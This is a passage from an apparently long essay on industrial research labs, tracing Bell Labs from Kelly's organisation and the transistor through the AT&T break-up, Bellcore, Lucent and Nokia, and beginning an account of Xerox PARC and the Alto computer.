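The first was research and what Kelly called fundamental development. Neither had a schedule, because nobody could say when a new idea would work. Researchers looked for new knowledge, and fundamental development engineers learned enough about a new device to design practical versions of it. Kelly wanted scientists as good as those in the best universities and believed they needed similar freedom. Professional managers ran the workshops, buildings and budgets so the scientists could concentrate on science.

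The second area was systems engineering, where engineers decided what the laboratory should build. The third was the development of specific equipment, which followed the systems engineers' plan closely. Development engineers made a laboratory model, then a second version to test in the field, and finally a design that Western Electric could manufacture.

Kelly also put development engineers inside the factories. He outlined the idea in 1943, and Bell Labs later opened branch laboratories at Western Electric plants, where the people finishing a design worked beside those who would produce it. *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much*, a trade article from shortly before the break-up, reported that about 30 per cent of the 1982 staff worked at seven such plants. So the engineers who took over a result often worked for the same laboratory as the scientists who had found it.

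### What the systems engineers did

About 10 per cent of Bell Labs' scientific and technical staff worked in systems engineering. Part of their job was to know things that a scientist in New Jersey could not easily find out, such as which cables were failing in Florida and what it cost to repair them. Kelly drew them from research, development and telephone operations, and made them a separate department in 1948. Gilliam explains in *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?* that they learned which materials wore out, how long repairs took and where a technical problem was holding up service. They could then take a costly problem to researchers who might solve it.

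When researchers discovered something new, systems engineers also asked whether the network could use it and whether it would be worth the money. Their studies led to television transmission over coaxial cable, a long-distance microwave radio system and a mobile radio telephone service. At times the systems engineering department was as large as the basic research group.

One Bell Labs executive liked to say that the new plastic covering its chemists developed for telephone cables saved more than the laboratory's entire research budget for the decade in which they did the work. He had been a chemist himself and may have exaggerated his profession's contribution, but the claim is plausible because research cost little compared with a network that contained enormous lengths of cable.

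Systems engineers could also delay a project until research had caught up. Before Bell Labs began to develop the Nike anti-aircraft missile, a study found that the necessary knowledge existed except in one area of radar. Development started only after researchers had filled that gap. Kelly had seen other large military projects try to save time by running research and development at the same time, and he thought this had slowed them down.

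Pierce admired this system but doubted that it could work without strong leaders. Under weak ones, he wrote, research could easily drift away from the company's purpose, and the rest of the company could ignore it. Systems engineers could lose touch with both current science and the factories. Kelly could often correct these problems himself because he visited laboratories, remembered what people had shown him a year earlier and overruled those he disagreed with. Another company could copy his organisation chart without having anyone who did this.

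### The transistor: why the first amplifier failed

Vacuum-tube amplifiers were bulky and often burned out. Kelly encouraged his physicists to look for new devices for the network. William Shockley, whom he had hired from MIT during the Depression, said this encouragement led him to start work on a solid amplifier. Shockley's group tried to build one from a semiconductor, a material such as silicon or germanium that conducts electricity less well than a metal.

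Their design used the field effect. A metal plate sits very close to a thin piece of semiconductor without touching it. A voltage on the plate creates an electric field, which should draw electrons toward the semiconductor's surface or push them away. With more mobile electrons, the material should carry more current. A small changing voltage on the plate would then control a larger current through the semiconductor, amplifying the signal. But the devices the group built barely worked.

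John Bardeen, a theoretical physicist, joined the group in early 1946, and Shockley asked him to find out why. According to *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (Riordan, 2010), Bardeen suggested that electrons were getting stuck at the surface in what he called surface states. The stuck electrons could not carry current, and their charge kept the field from reaching the material underneath.

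Few traps are needed to hold all the electrons that the plate attracts. A strong field of 10 million volts per metre draws about 5.5 × 10¹⁴ electrons to each square metre of surface. The same area of silicon has roughly 7 × 10¹⁸ atoms, so one trap for every 13,000 surface atoms would be enough.

Bardeen's idea explained the failure but did not provide an amplifier. The managers encouraged him and Walter Brattain, an experimental physicist, to do basic research on the surface states instead of telling him to try another design, and the two spent more than a year on it. In November 1947 they made an unexpected discovery that led them to a different device, the point-contact transistor, which they had working that December. It had two fine metal contacts close together on a piece of germanium, and a small signal at one contact controlled a larger current at the other.

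Like Langmuir's work on blackened bulbs, this basic research began with a faulty device, and colleagues were ready to use the answer.

### From a laboratory device to a product

Gertner explains that Bell Labs' managers used the word "innovation" only for something that was in use on a large scale and made a service better or cheaper, so they did not yet consider the transistor one. Kelly's organisation immediately formed a fundamental development group to learn how to design transistors for particular uses. Transistors went first into hearing aids, then into military equipment and the telephone network.

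Germanium was a poor material for transistors, which AT&T would need in very large numbers, because it is rare and germanium transistors tolerate heat badly. In the early 1950s Bell Labs asked Morris Tanenbaum, a chemist, to look for something better. Silicon was an obvious candidate because it is common and withstands higher temperatures, but he worked for months without success.

Metallurgists at Bell Labs had prepared thin layers of silicon for Tanenbaum, each with a controlled amount of impurity, which changes how the layer conducts. To make a transistor, he had to connect a wire to a very thin layer in the middle. One evening he returned to the laboratory and tried melting an aluminium wire straight through the surface, and the device worked. On 17 March 1955 he wrote in his notebook, "This looks like the transistor we've been waiting for", and added that it "should be a cinch to make".

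Tanenbaum knew that Western Electric would have to manufacture the transistor and that the telephone network would then use it in large numbers. Bell Labs had its own engineers at Western Electric's semiconductor plant in Allentown, Pennsylvania. It took about ten years to get from Shockley's failed amplifiers to a silicon transistor that was easy to manufacture, and the physicists, metallurgists and factory engineers who did the work were all employed by the same company.

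### Shannon and the cellular telephone

The mathematician Claude Shannon published his theory of communication in 1948, a few months after the first transistor worked. Nobody in the telephone business was waiting for it. Shannon showed how to measure information in bits, each of which is a choice between two equally likely possibilities. He also proved that every communication channel has a maximum rate at which people can send information through it with as few errors as they like. For a channel with a certain common kind of noise, the limit is

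C = W log₂(1 + S ÷ N)

where C is the number of bits per second, W is the range of frequencies the channel carries, and S ÷ N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Take a telephone line that carries a range of 3,000 hertz, with a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise. Log₂(1,001) is about 10, so the limit is about 30,000 bits per second. Computer modems came close to that rate on ordinary telephone lines only in the 1990s.

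The theory gave engineers the limit on how well a system could perform, but not a method for building one that reached it. Its largest uses came decades later, with digital networks. Gertner quotes no plan or request that would explain AT&T's decision to support such work, and John Mayo, a later president of Bell Labs, told him that one can only speculate about why Kelly's generation invested so much in "the unknown".

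Shannon's example does not support leaving scientists entirely alone. Before 1948 he worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns, on secret codes and on carrying calls more efficiently, and he often advised other engineers. He juggled and rode a unicycle in the corridors mostly after the theory had made him a celebrity, and Gilliam judges that he achieved very little in that period compared with his earlier life. When Shannon left for MIT in 1956, he wrote that his freedom had seemed "something of a special favor".

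The cellular telephone had an obvious use but took even longer to reach customers. In the late 1940s, Bell Labs engineers had the idea of dividing a city into small areas, or cells, so that distant cells could use the same radio channels. If a city has 210 channels, a single tall mast can carry 210 calls at once, because two calls on the same channel would interfere. With 70 cells, each with a weak transmitter, the channels can be split into seven groups of 30, with neighbouring cells using different groups. Each cell carries 30 calls, so the city carries 2,100.

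A call has to change channels when the caller drives from one cell to the next, so the network needs fast automatic switching. It also needs radio frequencies, and the Federal Communications Commission, the national regulator, resisted setting them aside until the early 1970s. Technicians began testing a system in Chicago only in the late 1970s. A company that uses a 10 per cent discount rate must get back more than 17 dollars after 30 years for each dollar it spends at the start. AT&T could keep working on the idea for that long, but a company with competitors might have pushed harder for the frequencies.

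### The price of keeping the monopoly

AT&T's monopoly depended on the government's consent. In January 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, alleging that the two had shut other manufacturers out of the market for telephone equipment. While the case was open, AT&T's managers did not want to draw attention to their power by charging high prices for the transistor.

In 1952 Bell began to license its transistor patents to other companies on standard terms. Each company paid a $25,000 advance on future royalties. More than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day course that April on how to make transistors. According to PBS (1999), Kelly had another motive besides the lawsuit: he expected other laboratories to improve the transistor in ways that would help AT&T. Sony took a licence in 1953 and had a very successful pocket radio by 1957.

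*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) measured the effect of licensing by comparing how often later patents cited Bell's transistor patents and similar patents from other companies. Citations to Bell's patents jumped relative to the others after licensing began. People who had attended the courses increased their patenting most relative to their usual level, though most of the additional patents came from inventors who had not attended. A later cut in royalties made no further difference, which suggests that access and teaching mattered more than the exact price.

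The lawsuit ended on 24 January 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. AT&T kept Western Electric, largely because the Defense Department argued that breaking up the company would harm national security. In exchange, AT&T had to license its 7,820 existing patents for free and later ones for reasonable fees. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. Fifty-eight per cent of the patents had their main use outside telecommunications, where AT&T could now earn nothing from them.

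### What happened when the patents became free

Watzinger and colleagues used the decree to test whether Bell's patents had been holding back other inventors. They chose Bell patents from before the lawsuit began in 1949, so the case could not have influenced what Bell patented. They matched 4,533 of these with about 70,000 patents owned by others, each from the same year and technical class and with the same number of citations before 1949. Inventors who built on a Bell patent still had to cite it after the decree made it free, so the economists used citations to count follow-on inventions.

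Bell's patents and the matched patents received similar numbers of citations until 1954, when AT&T offered to license its patents as part of a settlement. From 1955 to 1960, the Bell patents were cited more often. The economists estimate that without the decree, other companies would have cited a typical Bell patent about 0.115 times a year. The actual figure was 0.020 higher, an increase of 17 per cent. If the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents, it amounted to about 940 additional citations over six years.

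Young, small companies and individual inventors increased their citations of Bell's patents by 32 per cent, and others by about 6 per cent. GE, Westinghouse and the Radio Corporation of America already had access to the patents through agreements with Bell, and their citations did not rise, so it is unlikely that Bell's fields had just become more popular. The economists valued the additional inventions at up to 5.7 billion dollars in present-day money, or 5.8 billion in the published version, according to the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021). This is an upper limit because it assumes that nobody would have made these inventions without the free patents.

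Follow-on invention did not increase in telecommunications equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Other manufacturers could now use Bell's patents, but the operating companies still bought from Western Electric, so a competitor's new telephone or switch had almost no buyers. In the 2020 version of their study, Watzinger and colleagues again found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

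The long-term evidence is less clear. In the 2017 version, other companies' patenting also grew by about a quarter in narrow fields where Bell had patents, compared with related fields where it had none. But that growth began in 1953, before AT&T offered its patents, so the decree cannot explain all of it. The earlier licensing of the transistor may have contributed.

Bell Labs itself lost little and kept growing, though its staff built slightly less on their own earlier patents and moved toward communications, the only business AT&T could now enter. AT&T's money came from telephone bills, and its own network could still use whatever the staff invented. A company that sold products in open markets would probably have cut research if it had to give away the results. Penzias later said that AT&T had given some information away because it could not enter new businesses anyway.

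### Picturephone, the Arpanet and slow adoption

Bell Labs also developed products customers did not want. The Picturephone, a telephone with a screen, came out in the 1960s and was too expensive and clumsy to succeed. AT&T could afford the mistake, and it had no competitor from whose sales it might have learned of it sooner.

Bell Labs managers made a more serious misjudgement about the Arpanet, a network that linked computers at different sites and later led to the internet. The Defense Department's research agency paid for it, and the first sites began operating in 1969. The managers saw no value in it, although communications was their company's business. Their systems engineers were expert at judging what the telephone network needed, but that process had no obvious place for an idea for a different kind of network.

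The monopoly also held back new technology. According to the National Research Council, the Bell System adopted several of its laboratory's new technologies late or never, because it was under little pressure to improve its services quickly. The Bell System also did not let customers attach other companies' equipment to their telephone lines until the government intervened. Bell Labs' achievements alone are therefore not enough to judge the monopoly, since nobody can count the inventions that outsiders might have made if they had been able to sell them to telephone users.

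### Freedom, mission or monopoly

Scientists at Bell Labs had more freedom than most industrial researchers, but less than the lab's reputation suggests. When John Pierce arrived in 1936, his managers told him to do research on vacuum tubes and gave him no further direction. He found this so confusing that he later called it close to "cruel and unusual punishment". He worked out what to do by talking to colleagues who needed better tubes. Gilliam reports that basic researchers also could not refuse another group's request for help, and Tanenbaum called their position "circumscribed freedom".

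Riordan gives more weight to the mission. Researchers could follow their own ideas so long as the subject might one day improve communications, and he argues that this is why Bell Labs could turn the surface-state research into a device almost at once. Pierce said of the laboratory's staff that "someone depended on them for something, and was anxious to get it". But the mission cannot be the whole explanation, because telephone companies in other countries also needed better amplifiers and, according to Gertner, did not do this kind of research.

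Many of those foreign companies were national monopolies, so a monopoly was not enough either. Someone had to choose to spend its money on physics and mathematics. Kelly did, hiring Shockley and other gifted scientists in the 1930s, when few universities or companies could afford them. He was also lucky that electronics was young and that the Second World War brought the laboratory large military projects in radar and related fields.

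But the monopoly is the hardest of the three to replace. Another company can give its scientists freedom and a practical mission, as GE did with Langmuir, and can put engineers in its factories. Without a protected income, it will find it much harder to fund work on a cellular telephone for 30 years or to keep paying for research after losing the patents. Pierce wrote in 1975, nine years before the break-up of AT&T, that Kelly had worked with the steady income of a telephone service and may have overestimated how much research the country could expect from industry in future.

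## Bell Labs after the break-up of AT&T

In the summer of 1974 William Baker, the president of Bell Labs, warned a US Senate subcommittee that "disintegration of the Bell System will destroy Bell Laboratories". He added that the idea that the laboratory could carry on without the telephone companies and Western Electric would be laughable "were it not so sinister and so ominous". The government sued to break up AT&T that November, and the break-up took effect in 1984. Bell Labs still exists, now under its fourth owner, but it does much less of the open-ended science that Baker was defending.

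His colleagues made a more practical case in *Physics Today* (AIP, 1976). A new long-distance switching system had cost Western Electric more than $400 million, including $150 million for development, and they thought no company with a smaller commitment to research could have managed it. When the British Post Office wanted a much smaller switch, it had to bring five companies together. Bell's managers also expected that if different companies owned the laboratory and the network, their engineers would have to guard secrets instead of discussing problems.

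### What the break-up changed

The government accused AT&T's local companies of refusing to connect rival long-distance carriers and other manufacturers' equipment, and of buying mostly from Western Electric. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up the local companies, and on 1 January 1984 they became seven independent regional companies, soon nicknamed the Baby Bells. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs.

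The local companies stopped paying AT&T the share of their revenue that had helped fund research. AT&T could still fund research from its own revenue, but it now had to compete for that revenue with carriers such as MCI and Sprint. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, also lost its guaranteed customers. Western Electric's share of the former Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986, according to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022).

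The break-up comes close to a natural experiment because it changed the laboratory's funding and competition while most of the scientists stayed in the same buildings. But the comparison is imperfect, since there was only one Bell Labs, some of its staff left for a new laboratory, and mobile telephones and the internet transformed the industry over the same years.

### The first years

Baker's prediction looked wrong at first. Noll (1987), in *Bell system R&D activities*, found that the break-up had caused no major change in staffing or funding. But he expected competition to make Bell Labs more secretive and worried that its funding would become less stable. A small sign of the secrecy had already appeared. Some scientists had been working with colleagues who left for the regional companies' laboratory, and AT&T wanted to hold back their joint results until some time after it had applied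 for patents.

Watzinger and Schnitzer used patents to estimate how the break-up affected Bell's own inventiveness. To estimate how many patents the Bell System would have filed if it had stayed whole, they built a composite of other companies whose patenting had followed Bell's before 1982. The composite was 49 per cent IBM, 40 per cent Kodak and 11 per cent General Electric. From 1982 to 1990 Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this composite, a difference of 24 per cent of Bell's earlier average.

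The economists found that Bell's successors filed about 16 more important patents a year than expected. The Bell System had averaged 42.5 a year. They counted a patent as important if it was among the most cited tenth in its field and year, and estimated the expected number from a composite matched on that measure. They suggest that AT&T as a monopolist had held back from inventions that would replace its own products, which is the effect Arrow described.

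The patent figures are good evidence against a sudden collapse, but they are little help in judging basic research. A patent count would leave out Shannon's theory of communication, for example, which AT&T published. The figures also stop in 1990, before the largest changes at the laboratory, and some patents from the 1980s must have come from research that the old levy had funded.

### Bellcore, a laboratory with seven owners

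The settlement also required the regional companies to set up a common technical organisation, Bell Communications Research (Bellcore), for reasons of national security. Dinger, in *Telcordia Technologies, Inc*, reports that about 4,000 of its staff came from Bell Labs. About 350 of them formed its applied research department. *Physics Today* (AIP, 1984) reported that each regional company paid a seventh of the department's $72 million budget, and that a council with one vice president from each region voted on the size of each research programme. The arrangement resembled the old levy on a small scale, except that any of the seven companies could eventually withdraw.

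Joint funding worked as long as the owners served separate regions. If a shared project cost $7 million and saved each of the seven companies $3 million, each would pay $1 million and come out $2 million ahead. If the seven competed for the same customers, however, the project would lower all their costs equally, and they might pass most of the saving on to customers through price cuts. One company might then prefer to spend $7 million alone on an invention that would take $10 million of business from the other six.

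Bellcore's owners, the seven regional companies, began to see one another as competitors within a few years. US West gave notice that it would leave when its funding commitment ran out in 1990, but stayed after Bellcore agreed to do private work for single owners and keep the results from the others for two years. Even so, the regional companies took more of their confidential projects to equipment manufacturers and built up their own laboratories, often with people hired away from Bellcore. Hoke adds in *Bellcore May Find New Life After Sale* that many of Bellcore's more talented senior researchers had been leaving quietly for several years.

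Bellcore's seven owners put it up for sale in April 1995. It had 6,000 employees, a budget of $1 billion a year and no profits (Andrews, *Psst! Want to Buy a Research Lab?*). A Pacific Bell executive, speaking for all seven, said that most of what they needed from Bellcore now differed from company to company. *BELLCORE BUY MARKS END OF BELL ERA* (Gregson, 1996) put the rumoured price at $700 million. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), an engineering contractor that worked mainly for the government, bought Bellcore and renamed it Telcordia.

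According to the chief executive, SAIC was buying a software business with annual sales of $650 million and a consulting business with annual sales of $350 million. SAIC later resold the company to two private equity firms for $1.35 billion, according to Converge Digest's *SAIC to sell Telcordia*. Bellcore's commercial value was therefore as a customer-funded software house. Its research programme changed radically once it had to find support outside the regional companies.

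### Bell Labs moves closer to the business

Arno Penzias, a physicist who had shared a Nobel Prize for detecting radiation left over from the Big Bang, ran research at Bell Labs through these years. In 1984 he hoped the break-up would show that research was good for a competitive business.

The larger change for Penzias's scientists came in 1989, when AT&T divided itself into business units. The physical sciences had made up roughly 80 percent of research, and software and networking the rest. Penzias moved the split to about 50-50, according to a 1998 profile of the laboratory in MIT Technology Review. Robotics lost support, and so did areas of physics, such as superconductivity, that seemed unlikely to affect the business. From the early 1990s about half the researchers worked on joint projects with a business unit. Either side could propose a project, both supplied staff, and each project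 had milestones and a timetable.

Joint projects gave researchers a definite internal customer in the business units. Because these units had products to sell against competitors, they had much more say over the work than the old systems engineers had had. Morale fell in the early 1990s, and scores of veteran researchers left. So many went to the University of California at Santa Barbara that those who stayed at Bell Labs called the university "Bell Labs West".

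Basic research did survive. A group of about 140 people kept working on physics and related sciences, and nearly half of its projects looked more than 20 years ahead. Alan Gelperin studied how slugs remember smells, and used that knowledge to build an electronic nose that could tell broccoli from lettuce at a supermarket checkout. Tony Tyson mapped dark matter, the invisible material thought to make up most of the universe. His image-processing methods went into a fingerprint lock and a tool for finding faults in computer chips. From 1990 to 1997, other scientists cited Bell Labs' leading papers in the physical sciences nearly 19,000 times. IBM came second, with about 13,000 citations.

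Scientists who knew the laboratory well disagreed about the result. Charles Townes, who had won a Nobel Prize for the physics behind the laser, thought the country had lost something valuable, though he did not know what the managers could have done differently. Penzias agreed that something had been lost, "especially in the physical sciences". Tyson, however, believed that pressure from the company made discovery more likely, perhaps more likely than at any time since the 1950s. All three spoke during a boom, when the parent company's shares had risen by 430 per cent in about two years.

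### Lucent and the crash

At the end of 1995 AT&T's directors chose to split the company again, this time without a court order. Lucent Technologies became the parent company of Bell Labs, receiving its name and most of the laboratory, along with AT&T's equipment factories. About a quarter of the researchers stayed with AT&T in a new organisation called AT&T Labs. The companies descended from the Bell System employed about 1,920 researchers in 1997, compared with 1,200 in 1981, according to Noll's figures, which the National Research Council cites in its 2006 report.

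Lucent spent roughly 1 per cent of its revenue on Bell Labs research, compared with the Bell System's 0.3 per cent in the 1960s. But Lucent's revenue was much less steady than the Bell System's income from telephone bills, because it came from selling equipment to telephone companies, many of which were building networks with borrowed money. When the telecoms boom ended around 2001, the telephone companies had far more capacity than they could use, and they stopped buying.

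Berman (2003) reported in *At Bell Labs, Hard Times Take Toll on Pure Research* that Lucent lost more than $28 billion in two years and at one point dimmed the hallway lights to save money. The research budget fell from $350 million in the mid-1990s to about $115 million, and the research staff from about 1,100 to 400. Some of the researchers had moved to businesses that Lucent spun off, so not all of this was a loss to science. But Agere, the chip-making spin-off, no longer had a central research laboratory. AT&T also cut its support for research at AT&T Labs, from nearly $140 million in 2001 to less than $60 million in 2004.

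Chilin Shih, a linguist at Bell Labs, had spent years trying to make computer speech sound natural. In 1999 she described the problem to a physicist, Greg Kochanski, who sketched a possible solution on a cafeteria napkin, and together they began to model the muscles of the mouth. People admired Bell Labs for chance collaborations like this one.

In the spring of 2002, managers for the first time reviewed all 50 of the laboratory's research projects and ranked them by quality and relevance to the company. Speech research ranked low. Jeff Jaffe, the head of research, thought the field was fairly mature and its next breakthrough too far off. To save the department, Shih and her colleagues had offered to build software that would answer customers' emails and calls, but Jaffe turned them down because it was not a research project. Lucent closed the department that November, and several of its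 members went on to universities.

### Alcatel, Nokia and the centenary

Lucent merged with the French equipment maker Alcatel in 2006, and the Finnish company Nokia took over the combined business in 2016. When Bell Labs turned 100 in February 2025, Nokia (2025) listed the laboratory's current fields as space communications, quantum technology, artificial intelligence, sensing and what it called foundational technologies. The Murray Hill headquarters, where 6,000 people once worked, had about 1,000 that year, though the laboratory also had staff in other countries.

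Marcus Weldon, president of Bell Labs until 2021, complained in August 2026 that its staff had fallen to nearly half of the 1,200 he had led. He was guessing from what he saw on LinkedIn, according to The Mobile Network's *Nokia rejects criticism from former Bell Labs President* (2026). Nokia would not give a figure, but replied that Bell Labs remained "a deeply important part of Nokia", with a record of turning research into commercial technology. The company has merged the laboratory's two research divisions under Guru Parulkar, a former Intel executive. Fierce Network's *Nokia defends Bell Labs future after ex-chief blasts cuts* reports that he arrived about two months before the dispute. Nokia also plans to move the laboratory from Murray Hill to a smaller building by 2028.

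The laboratory still has significant achievements. Its researchers helped develop the large antenna arrays that 5G mobile networks use, and they are working on 6G. These projects are long by most companies' standards, but they are for products that Nokia sells.

### The effect on telecommunications research

The National Research Council's committee tried to find out what had happened to research across the industry. Researchers told it that 80 to 90 per cent of the work at the former Bell laboratories was now short-term, with returns expected within a few months to a couple of years. The committee could not check this because companies keep such records private or never made them.

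Publication counts are a rougher but more objective measure. Industry authors wrote about 70 per cent of the papers in a leading communications journal in 1970, and about 7 per cent in 2003. At two large conferences in 2005, US companies contributed 50 of 1,352 papers, including six from Lucent. One reviewer of the report pointed out that some of this decline could reflect a greater preference for patents and work on technical standards. Universities were also publishing more, and the journal comparison begins 14 years before the break-up. The figures are consistent with what the researchers said, but they cannot show how much of the decline was due to the court-ordered break-up.

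The committee blamed spillovers, which it called "free-riding". Cable television companies, for instance, built their networks in the 1990s with optical technology from Bell Labs and from government-funded research. Free-riding had mattered less while AT&T ran most of the network. After the break-up, if a telephone company paid to develop a better switch, its competitors would buy the same switch from the same manufacturer. The regional companies therefore left research to their suppliers, which concentrated on improvements they could keep proprietary.

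### Four explanations for the decline

The loss of the monopoly explains why research became more short-term. Rob Calderbank, who led research at AT&T Labs, argued in Noll's *Report of Workshop on Basic Research in Telecommunication* (2003) that the regulated company had earned more the more it invested, which encouraged open-ended research. But the loss of the monopoly does not explain the timing of the cuts, because the number of researchers rose for more than a decade after 1984. AT&T was still a very large long-distance company for most of that time, so it lost its protection gradually.

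Managers had some freedom in how Bell Labs changed. AT&T's executives created the business units and later chose to separate Lucent, and Penzias decided which sciences should shrink. Under other leaders, the laboratory might have kept more of its physics research. However, many large companies that no court had broken up were also turning away from basic research in the same decades, so it is hard to blame the loss mainly on the people who ran AT&T.

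The crash caused most of the cuts to budgets and jobs, but it can't explain the joint projects or the departures of the early 1990s, which came during good years for the industry. It also hit Bell Labs as hard as it did partly because of the break-up. Telephone companies can put off buying equipment for years, and by 2001 Bell Labs depended on those purchases. The old Bell System would have had a bad recession too, but its customers would have kept paying for calls, and that revenue would have kept funding research.

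Perhaps the field had also run out of easy gains. Jaffe said this had happened in speech research, and the experts at Noll's workshop thought the physical connections of the network were no longer the main challenge. By one estimate at the time, 90 per cent or more of the country's optical fibre capacity was idle, which left little reason to pay for a faster laser. But Watzinger and Schnitzer found that the number of narrow technical areas in which inventors were patenting was about 9 per cent higher after the break-up than similar fields would suggest, so telecommunications as a whole still had many problems worth solving. A lack of easy gains would help explain why physics lost more than software, but not why software researchers also had to produce results within a few years.

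Losing the monopoly is the most convincing underlying cause, because it made the laboratory vulnerable to the other three. The experiment cannot prove this, since nobody knows what the Bell System would have done if it had survived until its customers had mobile telephones and the internet.

### What customers gained

Research was not the purpose of the break-up, which went well by most other measures. Noam (1994), in *10 Years After Bell's Breakup*, reported that 94.2 per cent of American households had a telephone in 1993, up from 91.4 per cent ten years earlier. Among the poorest fifth, the share rose from 80.1 to 83.7 per cent. Telephone charges rose half as fast as inflation, and equipment prices became some of the lowest in the world. Noam accepted that new technology deserved part of the credit, and comparing two dates cannot separate its effect from that of competition.

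The patent evidence is stronger because it includes a comparison group. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it had not. Patenting in the two groups followed the same path until 1982. Patenting by American inventors then rose 19 per cent more in Bell's fields, with a margin of error from 7 to 31 per cent. The increase was about 1,065 patents a year, ten times the shortfall at Bell's successors, and came from companies with no connection to Bell.

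More than half of the extra patents came from companies that were already inventing in closely related fields. The monopoly had apparently been keeping capable competitors out, as the government had alleged. But a patent count gives the transistor the same weight as a better telephone plug, and losing one discovery as important as the transistor could outweigh many small inventions. Such a loss would also take decades to show. The National Research Council thought the full effect was probably not yet visible in 2006, because the industry was still using older discoveries, but its committee did not want to bring back the Bell System.

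### A levy without a monopoly

In *The future of AT&T Bell Labs and telecommunications research*, Noll (1991) argued that it was no longer fair for AT&T to pay most of the research bill for an entire industry. He thought the country could have both competition and a protected laboratory, and he proposed a national research institute funded by a tax on the gross revenue of every service provider. Because all providers would pay the same rate, none could undercut the others by refusing to contribute.

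By 2003 he wanted the laboratory to have about 1,200 researchers and $300 million a year from a 3 per cent excise tax on the industry, according to Research Money's *Boosting long-term telecom research subject of new debate as industry crisis lingers*. That would have matched research at Bell Labs just before the break-up. The sum was modest, since an industry with revenue of $300 billion could raise it with a charge of 0.1 per cent.

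Finding money for a national institute would be easier than replacing the colleagues who had once told Bell Labs scientists which cables were failing. The institute would have no such colleagues because it would have no network or factories, and the workshop's participants could not agree on a substitute. Companies could lend staff, but in the participants' experience they usually lent junior people they could spare. The participants also considered Bellcore a failed attempt at sharing. Calderbank added that government funding would require evidence of harm to national security or competitiveness, not just proof that the Bell companies were doing less science.

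Noll later argued in an opinion article, *Telecommunication research crisis*, that dominant providers such as Verizon and AT&T should pay for basic research themselves instead of leaving the government to create new bureaucracies.

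## Xerox PARC: what Xerox used and what it let go

Xerox opened the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California in 1970, when its copier patents still gave it a monopoly. Within five years, researchers there had built a personal computer with windows and a mouse, a network to connect such computers, and a laser printer. Xerox made a great deal of money from the printer, but other companies made most of the money from the personal computer and the network.

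### Copier money and a distant laboratory

In the late 1950s a typical office copier sold for about $300 and made 15 to 20 copies a day. Haloid, the small company that became Xerox, had a machine that made much better copies but cost about $2,000 to build. Kodak, GE and IBM all declined to help sell it. According to *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002), Haloid then leased the machine for $95 a month, including the first 2,000 copies, and charged 4 cents for each extra copy. Customers made about 2,000 copies a day. Over 20 working days the bill came to about $1,615, so a machine could earn back most of its manufacturing cost in a month. The company's revenue grew by 41 per cent a year for a dozen years and reached $2.5 billion in 1972.

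Copier growth began to slow at the end of the 1960s. Peter McColough, the chief executive, wanted Xerox to supply "the architecture of information", although his speechwriter later admitted that neither of them had a specific definition in mind. In 1969 Xerox paid about a billion dollars for Scientific Data Systems (SDS), a maker of large computers. Jack Goldman, the head of research, recalled in IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc’s Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985) that he had told McColough a company in the computer business needed a computer laboratory.

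Goldman put PARC within cycling distance of Stanford University so that researchers could mix with academics. Xerox's copier engineers and product planners were across the country in Rochester, New York. The distance protected PARC from short-term targets, but it also meant that few people elsewhere in Xerox knew the researchers or their work. In 1975, five years after PARC opened, Xerox closed SDS, the division most likely to use PARC's computer research. Bell Labs, by contrast, had Western Electric to manufacture its designs.

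### How Robert Taylor's group worked

George Pake, a physicist and PARC's first manager, hired Robert Taylor to help recruit computer scientists. Taylor had run the computing office of ARPA, the US defence research agency. The office funded much of the best university research in computing during the 1960s, so he knew whom to hire. Nine of the first 20 or so staff came from Berkeley Computer Corporation, a small company that Taylor had once tried to persuade Xerox to buy.

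The new staff wanted a PDP-10, a computer from SDS's competitor Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Xerox did not want photographs of DEC boxes arriving at its laboratory and suggested an SDS machine. The researchers calculated that writing a good operating system for the SDS machine would take three years, while they could build their own version of the PDP-10 in one. They built it, and it set a record for continuous availability on the Arpanet. Building it also taught them how to design hardware and where to find local suppliers.

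Alan Kay, one of the early researchers, said the founders had sworn that every system they built would be able to support 100 users. A programming language had to work for 100 programmers without constant help, and a personal computer had to be simple enough to build 100 times. Some colleagues thought that so much building was not research. James Mitchell, another early researcher, replied that nobody could tell whether an idea for a computer system was good without building the system.

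Managers did not assign projects. A researcher with an idea had to persuade others to work on it, which the staff called "Tom Sawyering", after the boy who talks his friends into painting a fence for him. Taylor also held meetings in a room full of beanbags, where staff presented ideas and their colleagues criticised them, sometimes brutally, according to the Computer History Museum's *Xerox PARC*. The researchers' own needs therefore guided their work, as systems engineers did at Bell Labs. This was a good way to learn what computer scientists wanted on their desks, but a much poorer way to learn what office managers would pay for.

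### The Alto and what ran on it

In September 1972 Butler Lampson and Chuck Thacker asked Kay, who worked in a neighbouring laboratory at PARC, whether he had any money. Kay had about $250,000 for new equipment and wanted small computers for his research with children. Lampson and Thacker offered to build him one. Thacker and Ed McCreight started on 22 November, and by 1 April 1973 the first Alto could display "Alto lives".

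PARC's engineers could build the Alto quickly because its processor had only about 160 chips. The processor itself did jobs, such as drawing the screen, that most computers of the time gave to separate circuits. It switched to whichever task was most urgent and ran the user's program only when no other task was waiting.

*Why Alto* (Lampson, 1972) put the Alto's cost at about $10,500 a machine, low enough for everyone in Lampson's laboratory to have one. The Alto stored every dot on its screen separately in memory, so a program could display any typeface or drawing. The planned screen of 825 by 620 dots needed about 32,000 words of memory at 16 dots to a word, which was at least half of the machine's 48,000 to 64,000 words. Memory made up about a third of the machine's cost, so the picture alone used around $2,000 worth. Lampson presented the Alto as an experiment on whether people would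 benefit from powerful computers of their own, and wrote that if the group's theories were wrong, "we can find out why".

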